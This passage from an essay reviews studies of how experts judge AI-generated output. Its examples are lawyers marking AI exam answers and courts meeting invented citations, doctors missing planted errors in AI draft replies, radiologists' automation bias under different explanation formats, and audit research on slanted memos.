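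In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) asked five advocates qualified to file cases in India's Supreme Court to mark AI answers to the exam for that qualification. The advocates marked each AI script alongside the script of the exam's top scorer, with neither labelled. On the paper about leading cases, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 62.4 and the human script averaged 74.4.

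The advocates criticised AI answers that left out the controlling case, cited a marginal one, or named a relevant case without explaining why it mattered, so real citations alone didn't satisfy them. The blinding was probably imperfect, because Juvekar and colleagues report that some AI answers began with phrases like "As an aspiring Advocate on Record". The marking scheme also required the advocates to assess citations, as the Polish one did, so neither study shows how often specialists would notice these faults without that instruction.

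### Invented citations in professional work

Some invented citations get past professionals. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in a US federal court in California, a lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at another firm, who worked it into the text. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge serving as the court-appointed special master, found in a May 2025 order that about nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cases did not exist. As far as he could tell, nobody at either firm had checked the citations before filing. After he questioned two of the citations, the lawyers filed a corrected version that still contained AI-generated errors. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

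The lawyers' mistake is poor evidence about persuasion, because they never checked the citations against the law. They may have trusted the way the outline looked, or assumed that a colleague had done the research. Wilner's reaction is more relevant. He wrote that he had been "persuaded (or at least intrigued) by the authorities that they cited", and discovered the problem when he tried to read them. He also said he had nearly included the false material in an order. This is only one person's account, but it describes citations making an argument more convincing to an expert until he looked them up.

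The database of 1,598 court cases mentioned earlier can't show how often invented citations succeed, because it omits invented rulings that nobody looked up.

Consultants have made the same mistake. In 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte review of the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report, which cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the revised version, published in October, that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, and it agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee.

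Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, discovered the errors when he read the report. He told the Associated Press that he became suspicious when he saw a book attributed to a colleague, because he had never heard of it and its title was outside her field. He could tell the reference was false without looking it up, but officials who didn't know her work would have had to check. According to the revised report, the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. If so, the invented references may have made the report look better researched without leading anyone to a wrong conclusion.

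## Doctors rating and checking draft replies to patients

Many patients now write to their doctors through a patient portal, a clinic's secure website, and an AI model may draft the reply. The doctor can send the draft, edit it or ignore it. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI this way, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Researchers have studied both rating answers and approving drafts, and length seems to affect the two tasks differently. Unlike a rater, who only has to give a score, a doctor who approves a draft has to read it, correct it and take responsibility for what the patient receives.

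### Rating the answers

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early comparison in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They took 195 questions that physicians had answered on a public forum and had ChatGPT answer them too. Clinicians who didn't know the source preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. The clinicians rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians', according to Healthcare Economist's *AI outperforms physicians in answering patient’s questions* (2023). They judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', according to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*.

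The physicians' answers had a median of 52 words and ChatGPT's had 211, so the evaluators' preference for ChatGPT's answers could reflect length as well as content. The makers of some medical benchmarks penalise long answers for this reason. The evaluators also didn't check whether the answers were accurate.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with online participants, who also preferred the chatbot. When the researchers coded the answers, they found that the chatbot's longer ones had more structure, more medical and emotional information, and more praise for seeking help. Clinicians who find replies more empathetic and readable don't always rate them as more accurate. In an experiment by Kaur and colleagues, which Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, 49 health professionals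 scored GPT-3.5's replies higher than doctors' for empathy and readability, but not significantly higher for accuracy or relevance. The experiment used only ten replies from each source, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, measured the association between a reply's length and satisfaction with it. They took 59 patients' messages and the clinicians' original replies from health records at Stanford, then generated AI replies to the same messages. Six clinicians rated the replies for information quality and empathy. But the researchers analyzed length only against the satisfaction ratings, which came from 30 laypeople who had not written the messages.

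| Replies | Average length (characters) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Standardized coefficient for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 254 | 3.05 | 0.23 (p = 0.002) |
| AI | 1,471 | 3.96 | 0.10 (p = 0.16) |

The coefficient of 0.23 means that satisfaction was 0.23 standard deviations higher when a clinician's reply was one standard deviation (about 200 characters) longer. Kim and colleagues suggest that very short replies put people off. If so, an extra sentence or two would help a 250-character reply but add little to a 1,500-character one.

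This is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. Clinicians' replies were shortest in internal medicine, averaging 146 characters, but the coefficient there was close to zero (0.006). The difference between 0.23 and 0.10 could also be due to chance, since the p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07 for each. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* provides somewhat better support. Patients rated the length of answers about weight-loss surgery on a scale where 3 was ideal, and found physicians' answers a little too short (2.4) and AI answers a little too long (3.4).

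Doctors may also think longer answers are more accurate. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, writing some answers from scratch and editing GPT-4o drafts for the others. The answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, and the edited drafts averaged 335. Other doctors in the group, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the edited drafts higher for accuracy and completeness.

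The drafts may have been more accurate, but there was no answer key, so some of the higher rating could instead be the kind of bias that padding produced at NeurIPS. These explanations are hard to distinguish in medicine, because leaving something out can make advice wrong. For example, one patient asked about rest after surgery, and the answer said that complete bed rest was not recommended and that they could resume their daily activities. The doctors rated this answer inaccurate and harmful. A longer answer would have had room for the exceptions.

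### A case where doctors preferred the shorter answers

Length doesn't make up for a bad answer, at least when the raters know the subject. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from the drug information centre of Hannover Medical School with answers from ChatGPT 3.5. The 70 questions were about drug treatment, and nearly all had been sent to the centre by physicians. The centre's answers had a median length of 77 words, and ChatGPT's had a median of 186. The three evaluators were a doctor with one year of experience, another with four, and a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23.

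| | One year | Four years | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the physicians' answer | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Found a factual error in the physicians' answer | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Found a factual error in ChatGPT's answer | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |
| Recognized ChatGPT's answer as AI | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows that the blinding failed. The evaluators, who were also authors of the study, almost always knew which answer came from a machine, and may have marked it down or checked it more closely for mistakes. They also agreed poorly about which answers contained errors. But some of the errors were clearly factual. ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative.

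This study and the one by Ayers and colleagues both compared short answers by physicians with much longer ones by ChatGPT, but reached opposite verdicts. The obvious difference is that at Hannover a senior physician approved every physician's answer, and Krichevsky and colleagues estimate that each took between 30 minutes and two hours. The questions were also harder and in German, and the evaluators' definition of quality counted irrelevant or redundant information against an answer. The Hannover result may not hold for other models or evaluators. In a Danish study that Krichevsky and colleagues cite, unblinded evaluators rated GPT-4's answers to clinicians' drug questions at least as good as physicians' answers in 48 of 49 cases.

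### Approving drafts that contain errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch mistakes when they approve drafts, in a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, as PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports. They could edit each draft before they "sent" it. Four drafts contained planted errors:

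- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address it adequately. Only five caught the ketoacidosis. On average, doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four.

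Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a doctor has checked the content, which matters for hospitals that use editing rates to monitor their reviewers.

Afterwards 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. These opinions are partly understandable despite the missed errors, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. Biro and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the missed errors, as people pay less attention to a system that is usually right. They also mention automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even against one's own evidence, which experiments with radiologists have tested more directly.

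The researchers did not vary the style of the drafts, so the result shows that doctors missed errors but not why they missed them. A calm, well-organized reply about stomach viruses may have reassured them, or they may have read too fast. Some might have missed the diagnosis even without a draft, but the study couldn't test this because every doctor worked from AI drafts. Missed errors alone also don't measure how well doctors can tell flawed drafts from sound ones.

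Two of the four errors were visible in the text. The other two were omissions, so a doctor could find them only by thinking through the patient's message independently of the draft.

In the ophthalmologists' experiment, the doctors changed only 34 of 144 drafts when they could edit them directly. One doctor said of the drafts, "It changes our mindset." Another left in advice to wait a week before washing the head, although he would have said two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong".

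The doctors' working times suggest that nearly all the time saved came from approving drafts unchanged. Writing an answer took 52 seconds on average, and handling a draft took 28. But drafts that doctors edited took 50 seconds, about as long as writing from scratch, which implies that they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged. The time saved is worthwhile if those drafts were right. Doctors did correct some serious mistakes, including a draft that denied that surgeons put needles in the eye, but there was no answer key to show how many they missed.

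### When length is a cost

The same doctors spent much of their editing effort on shortening the drafts. They either changed the text themselves or told the model what to change. Across both methods, Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions of unnecessary detail and 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content. One doctor complained of "a maze of information in the AI answers". But the answers that doctors changed themselves still averaged 264 characters, almost three times as many as the answers written from scratch.

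Doctors can find drafts too long even when they like them overall. Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, asked 16 primary care physicians to rate real staff replies and GPT-4 drafts without knowing which were which. The drafts averaged 91 words and the staff replies 65. The physicians rated the information about equally good and the drafts' communication style better. But they blamed wordiness for 13 of the 27 low style scores they gave AI drafts, compared with 7 of the 40 they gave staff replies. When they gave a low score for information, they more often called staff replies incomplete and AI drafts irrelevant.

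Finding one length that suits everyone would be hard. When two physicians judged whether they would rather start from a given draft reply than from a blank page, their ratings were almost unrelated (an intraclass correlation of 0.012, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In live systems, doctors leave most drafts unused. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analysed the records of 75 health professionals at a New York health system over ten months. The professionals started from the draft in 19.4% of cases. Physicians were more likely to use shorter drafts, while support staff preferred warmer ones. The association with length may not be causal, because short drafts may answer easier messages. More informative drafts were also used more often, so physicians weren't choosing drafts for brevity alone.

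Staff took a median of 331 seconds to reply using a draft and 355 seconds to write a reply from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But they rejected about four drafts for each one they used. Spending six seconds looking at each rejected draft would cancel the 24-second saving, and longer drafts make this more likely.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a 2024 study by Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues at the University of California San Diego, found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and sent longer replies, but did not reply faster. In one example, a 103-word draft to a patient with elbow pain included directions for finding test results that didn't exist yet, and the physician sent a 59-word reply instead. *A scoping review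 of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of such drafts and found low use in live systems, drafts longer than clinicians' own replies and inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden.

### How much a doctor would have to cut

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) announced a study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations and reported that AI drafts are often too long and may take more time to edit than a reply takes to write. The large number is misleading because, as Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues explain in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), those conversations contain clinicians' own replies, and the researchers used 144,000 of them to train models. They tested AI drafts on about 700 cases, using a language model to estimate how much editing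 each draft would need by matching it to a clinician's reply. No doctor edited the drafts, and the researchers did not measure how long editing or writing took.

The estimate is still useful, because it separates what a doctor would delete from what she would have to add. If M sentences match, D have to go and A are missing, then:

precision = M / (M + D)

recall = M / (M + A)

F1 = 2M / (2M + D + A)

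The best commercial model in the test was Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that listed the themes clinicians cover. Its F1 score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. That reduction is relative to deleting the whole draft and then writing the whole reply (2M + D + A), whereas a doctor who starts from a blank page only has to write the reply.

Using the published precision and recall, we can work out roughly what she would face if she wanted to send a ten-sentence reply:

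| Starting point | Sentences in the draft | To delete | To write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Small open models, basic prompt | 26 | 23 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with themes | 22 | 17 | 6 |
| Another clinician's reply | 10 | 7 | 8 |

With the Gemini draft she writes four fewer sentences, but she has to read 22 and remove 17. Deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one, so the draft might still save time. The last row suggests that the model isn't to blame for all of this editing. Clinicians differ so much in what they tell patients that a colleague's reply, though shorter, scores no better as a draft (0.24).

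The method also assumes that a doctor would insist on her own version of the reply. Some ophthalmologists left advice in place because it was "not completely wrong", which suggests that real doctors edit much less. If so, the Dartmouth figures overstate how much editing doctors would do and understate how much of the model's text would reach patients.

Much of the extra text has medical content, so it isn't strictly padding. Without special training or prompting, the models included a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies, and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 19%. Questions about symptoms appeared in only 2% of drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. According to the draft, the drug might require a change in diet, whereas the physician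 asked whether she could be pregnant.

A draft like this looks more complete than the physician's question, and a rater might well score it higher for thoroughness. Doctors may also expect a more complete draft to need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared two sets of draft replies to 51 patient messages, one from Epic, a large supplier of health records software, and one from a hospital's own models. They expected the hospital's drafts to need less editing and rated them higher, mainly on completeness and empathy, with smaller differences in correctness.

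Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the Dartmouth study, says colleagues report that drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit if a physician had to edit less than 30% of it. Shorter drafts would probably come closer to that threshold, and doctors would probably use more of them. It is less clear whether doctors would catch more errors, because a doctor who rejects drafts for being long rejects sound and flawed ones alike, and a shorter reply about a stomach bug would still have missed the child's ketoacidosis.

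## Radiologists shown AI diagnoses in different formats

In the simulation where doctors missed planted errors in draft replies to patients, all the doctors worked from the same drafts, so it couldn't show whether another format would have helped. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which radiologists saw AI diagnoses in three formats and the researchers knew which diagnoses were right. The 101 participants worked in the United States and averaged 13.6 years of medical experience.

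### One diagnosis, a list or a chain of reasoning

Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of teaching cases. For each patient, they read a description of about 55 words, looked at one or two CT or MRI images and typed a diagnosis, with no time limit. The researchers randomly assigned 24 of the radiologists to work without AI and the rest to receive one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which is now an old model.

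One patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and growths in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. Spitzer and colleagues published the advice for this case in all three formats:

- The standard output (24 radiologists) was three short paragraphs concluding that she had metastatic cancer, probably from a melanoma in the right eye.
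- The differential diagnosis (30 radiologists) was a ranked list of five possibilities, from metastatic carcinoma to sarcoidosis, with a short comment on each. Melanoma wasn't on it.
- The chain-of-thought explanation (23 radiologists) named metastatic ocular melanoma, gave six labelled reasons such as "Imaging Findings", and ended with a conclusion.

| Format | Prompt | Average words | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) |
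|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | "Diagnose the patient." | 63 | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | "Diagnose the patient by listing and explaining diagnoses." | 209 | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | "Diagnose the patient and explain step-by-step." | 189 | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

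The chain-of-thought group also outperformed the differential group by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3) and the standard group by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2), though the second interval nearly reaches zero. Radiologists found the advice about equally helpful in every format, so a survey of their opinions would not have revealed these differences.

### When the model was wrong

Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning worked best because it helped radiologists judge when to follow the model and when to override it. If so, the chain-of-thought group should have been better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. This table gives the percentage of the time that radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, or as the first item on its list:

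| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely with the short standard output as with the chain of thought. In both groups, they followed right diagnoses roughly 60 percentage points more often than wrong ones. So there is little sign that the chain of thought helped radiologists tell right diagnoses from wrong ones better than the standard output did, although it may have made them somewhat more willing to accept right ones.

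LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where some of the researchers work, warns in a press statement that short answers and unexplained lists can lead to misplaced confidence. The figures support this for lists, where the gap was at most 24 points, but not for short answers.

The chain-of-thought group also followed correct diagnoses just as often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%). If these radiologists had been checking the reasoning step by step, a faulty explanation should have made them less likely to accept the diagnosis, unless they were already sure of it from the images.

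These findings rest on very few errors. GPT-4 was wrong on five cases in the standard format and four in the chain-of-thought format, and its first choice was wrong on seven in the differential format. These weren't all the same cases, so some of the wrong diagnoses on the lists may simply have been more tempting.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages radiologists from thinking of a sixth. That could explain the melanoma case. But in three of the seven cases the correct diagnosis was second on the list, so the difficulty there was choosing among the listed options. The ranking may have influenced some radiologists, especially when the model marked its first choice "Best Fit", as it did for the woman with melanoma.

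### What changed besides the format

Each prompt produced a new text, so the formats differed in length, number of diagnoses, reasons given and accuracy as well as layout.

The chain-of-thought output was right on one more case than the standard output, which could account for much of the result. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 could raise a group's accuracy by up to about 4.6 points, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage, if nearly everyone followed it and nobody would have got the case right otherwise.

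The researchers tried to adjust for this difference in two ways. In a regression that controlled for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right, the chain-of-thought group still had 1.66 times the standard group's odds of a correct diagnosis (1.10 to 2.49). When the researchers included only cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 94.0% with the chain of thought, which no longer had the highest score.

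Spitzer and colleagues point out that the second method leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference. The percentages are consistent with a set of eight cases, and GPT-4 was probably right on all of them, since the differential group could hardly have scored 95.8% otherwise. The comparison therefore suggests that format matters little when the model is right, but it can't show which format helps radiologists catch the model's mistakes.

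The analysis also adjusted for the length of the advice, but the adjustment can't separate the effect of length from that of format. Everyone in a group read the same 20 outputs, so average length didn't vary within a group.

### Text and heatmaps from the same model

An earlier experiment with chest X-rays kept the accuracy of the advice equal across formats. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (*Fool Me Once?*, 2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained in reading chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 images with an AI suggestion, such as "Pneumonia", that was right 70% of the time. They saw only the suggestion for 20 images, and for the rest they also saw a written explanation, a heatmap of the areas that influenced the model, or both.

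Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when its diagnosis came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other three conditions. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 6.2 points lower with text alone than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points lower than with text and a heatmap together. But text had an advantage when the AI was right and the explanation was poor, and accuracy over all images did not differ significantly between the formats. Text alone therefore seems to have raised agreement without helping participants tell correct diagnoses from incorrect ones.

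Text explanations also made the AI look more accurate. Participants thought they were using four different models, and judged the one with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate on average than the one with text, though both used the same classifier and were equally accurate. This is one of the few direct measurements of perceived correctness among people with relevant training. However, the text differed from the heatmaps in content as well as style, because a sentence about fluid at the base of a lung contains a claim that a heatmap doesn't.

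Accurate content can mislead too. When the AI was wrong but the text contained mostly correct information, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with citations. Dermatology physicians who started with the right answer kept it against wrong AI advice in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no citation supported the advice, but in 8 of 23 when they judged that one did.

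Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that a chain of thought resembles human reasoning and so makes people more likely to defer to the model, even though the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. The X-ray results partly support the worry, but the recommendation is too strong for the present evidence. Spitzer's radiologists didn't follow wrong diagnoses more often when the diagnoses came with reasoning, and the reasoning may have helped them when the diagnosis was right.

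### Wrong suggestions with no argument attached

Radiologists can also follow a wrong suggestion that has no persuasive text. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard way to classify findings in breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

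| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so experience made a clear difference only when it was wrong. Even then, the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time.

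Automation bias alone could explain why an expert reviewer misses an error in a long, well-organized AI draft, so the draft's length and organization aren't necessarily the cause.

Pictures of the system in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show that it could also display a heatmap, so the suggestions weren't completely bare. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists working without AI. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions could have been harder to classify anyway, although that is unlikely to explain a drop of 60 points. In his review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or design-limited studies and doesn't establish how large the effects are.

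A newer experiment included readings without AI and found a smaller effect. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms after researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding. The rate was 41.7% for the least experienced and 30.0% for the most experienced.

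When the advice came with heatmaps, the overall rate fell to 17.8%. The researchers credit the heatmaps, but the radiologists apparently used them only in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so practice may have helped, even though the rounds were at least a month apart.

An AI system can mislead radiologists even when it displays no warning. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. They also looked at the cancers less. False alarms harmed their performance less, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Because a missing warning has no style, these radiologists must have been responding to the AI's verdict.

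Experience may protect readers more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment with nine readers, in which the AI sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without AI. But each figure comes from only 30 readings, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still performed poorly.

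### Reasoning shown after a list without the answer

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps physicians notice its wrong suggestions. They recruited 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu, seven at each of four levels from recent trainees to consultant haematologists. Each physician diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases three times, first alone, then with ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and finally with the model's reasoning and analysis as well.

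The list improved the physicians' scores (P = .006), mainly among those who weren't haematologists or had only just finished training. Adding the reasoning made no further significant difference. In the radiology experiment, by contrast, the list was the least useful format. The list may have helped more here partly because doctors rarely see these diseases and benefit from a reminder that they exist.

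Yu and colleagues called the model's response biased when its list of diagnoses omitted the correct one. After a biased response, physicians had 45.9 times the odds of not improving on their first answer (95% interval 6.2 to 5,868). After they had also seen the reasoning, the odds were 54.2 times as high (7.3 to 6,921).

The intervals are this wide because the study was small and probably almost nobody improved after a biased response. The two estimates are far too uncertain to show that the reasoning made matters worse, but there is no sign that it helped. The large odds ratios also don't prove that the model misled anyone, because the outcome combines physicians whose answers got worse with those whose answers stayed the same. A physician who doesn't recognize a rare disease won't learn its name from a list that omits it, and is unlikely to learn it from the reasoning about the ten wrong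 candidates.

A larger trial, described in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), also suggests that explanations don't reliably expose a model's mistakes. When 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, a biased AI system that explained its predictions lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points. The explanations did not help them recognize the bias.

Yu's physicians rated biased responses as much less useful, but they gave those ratings after the researchers had told them the true diagnosis. The low ratings therefore may not mean that the physicians had noticed something wrong on their own.

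## Audit reviewers and the way a memo is written

Accounting researchers studied how experts check memos long before AI models wrote any. In an audit, a junior auditor tests part of a company's accounts and files the evidence in workpapers, the written record of the audit. The junior also writes a memo that weighs the evidence and reaches a conclusion, for example that a customer will pay what it owes. A more senior auditor reviews the file, sends back questions and signs it off. The reviewer usually knows more about auditing than the junior but less about this customer. The tax lawyer is in a similar position, since she knows more about tax than about the eleven rulings in front of her.

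### Review as persuasion

In *The Audit Review Process* (1997), Rich, Solomon and Trotman proposed that audit review is partly persuasion. Preparers want the reviewer to accept their conclusion and think well of their work, so they tailor the memo to the reviewer. They can tailor its content by choosing which evidence to include, and its format by choosing what comes first and what gets the most space. Reviewers expect this and adjust for it, for instance by trusting some preparers less than others or looking for evidence the memo leaves out.

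Auditing researchers call a memo stylized if it stresses the evidence for its author's conclusion and plays down the rest. The author need not be dishonest. A junior auditor who believes that a customer will pay may put the best evidence for that first because it seems the most important.

### A memo slanted towards its conclusion

In *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions Documented in Audit Workpapers?*, Tan and Yip-Ow (2001) asked auditors to review the work of a preparer who had decided whether a client's major customer would pay its debt. Some reviewers read that the debt was collectible, and others read that it wasn't. The memo was either neutral or stylized to favour the preparer's conclusion.

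An invented example shows the difference. A neutral memo might read:

> The customer has renewed its bank loan and placed two new orders. It has missed its last three payment dates, and its sales fell by a fifth this year. On balance, the debt is collectible.

A stylized one might read:

> The customer's bank has shown its confidence by renewing the loan, and two new orders confirm that the business is trading well. Despite some delays in payment and a softer year for sales, the debt is collectible.

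Audit reviewers relied less on the preparer's conclusion when the memo was stylized, even though stylized writing normally helps to persuade. Machine learning experts, by contrast, thought better of a review when it was padded. The audit result is the clearest evidence of experts discounting how a case is presented.

The discount makes sense, because a slanted memo is weaker evidence for its conclusion. Suppose half of all doubtful debts are collectible. An even-handed junior concludes "collectible" for 90% of the good debts and 20% of the bad ones, so this conclusion is right 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, of the time. A junior who argues for the client whenever possible might conclude "collectible" for 95% of the good debts and 60% of the bad ones, and would then be right only 61% of the time. A reviewer who can tell from the memo which junior wrote it should trust the second junior's conclusion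 less.

The auditors' scepticism about slanted memos doesn't imply that they would see through a padded one. Headings and length work differently from slant. If a model adds headings to right and wrong memos alike, the reviewer should ignore them instead of marking the memo down. Slanting also changes the substance a little. In the invented example, "missed its last three payment dates" became "some delays in payment", and a reviewer can object to that without any theory about the author's motives.

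Reviewers can also resist a slant more easily when the memo includes the evidence against its conclusion. Tan and Yip-Ow's stylized memos played down the contrary evidence but still included it, whereas a memo that left it out could look neutral.

A reviewer who discounts the conclusion of every slanted memo becomes harder to convince, but she doesn't judge the debt more accurately unless she goes back to the evidence.

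### Knowing what to look for

In *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, Tan and Trotman (2003) studied when expecting a preparer's slant, or "stylization", helps a reviewer find mistakes. They looked at conclusion errors, where the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, and documentation errors, where the file doesn't properly record the work. They tested whether detection depended on which kind of error the preparer had emphasised, the reviewer's rank, and the reviewer's sensitivity to stylization.

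Higher rank did not always help reviewers. They bring a mental template of what to check, which helped or hindered them depending on how sensitive they were to stylization. For example, a manager who expects juniors to be too optimistic may go straight to the conclusion and overlook that nobody filed the customer's written confirmation of the debt.

Warnings about AI could have the same drawback. After a warning, students in the Boston University experiment described earlier checked ChatGPT's summaries more often, but not its maths. A tax lawyer who has heard a lot about invented rulings may confirm that all eleven rulings in the memo exist without noticing that it omits a twelfth that decides the question.

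### More evidence and a milder verdict

*The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos* (2003), by Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, found that a memo's format affected the judgements of both its writers and its reviewers. The memos assessed a company's control environment, meaning the management attitudes, supervision and division of duties that are supposed to prevent fraud. The study compared three formats. A supporting memo gives the evidence for the writer's assessment, a balanced memo gives the important evidence on both sides, and a component memo gives the important evidence on both sides for each part of the control environment separately. Component memos contained the most evidence, and their writers judged the risk of fraud to be lowest.

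The component memo is the closest of the three to a typical AI draft, which is long and covers each part of the subject in turn. Experience also seems to matter most with this kind of memo. Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis (2006) tested this in *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors' Ability to Identify Control Weaknesses*, with 108 auditors from large international firms. Half were preparers, who averaged four years' experience, and half were reviewers, who averaged almost nine.

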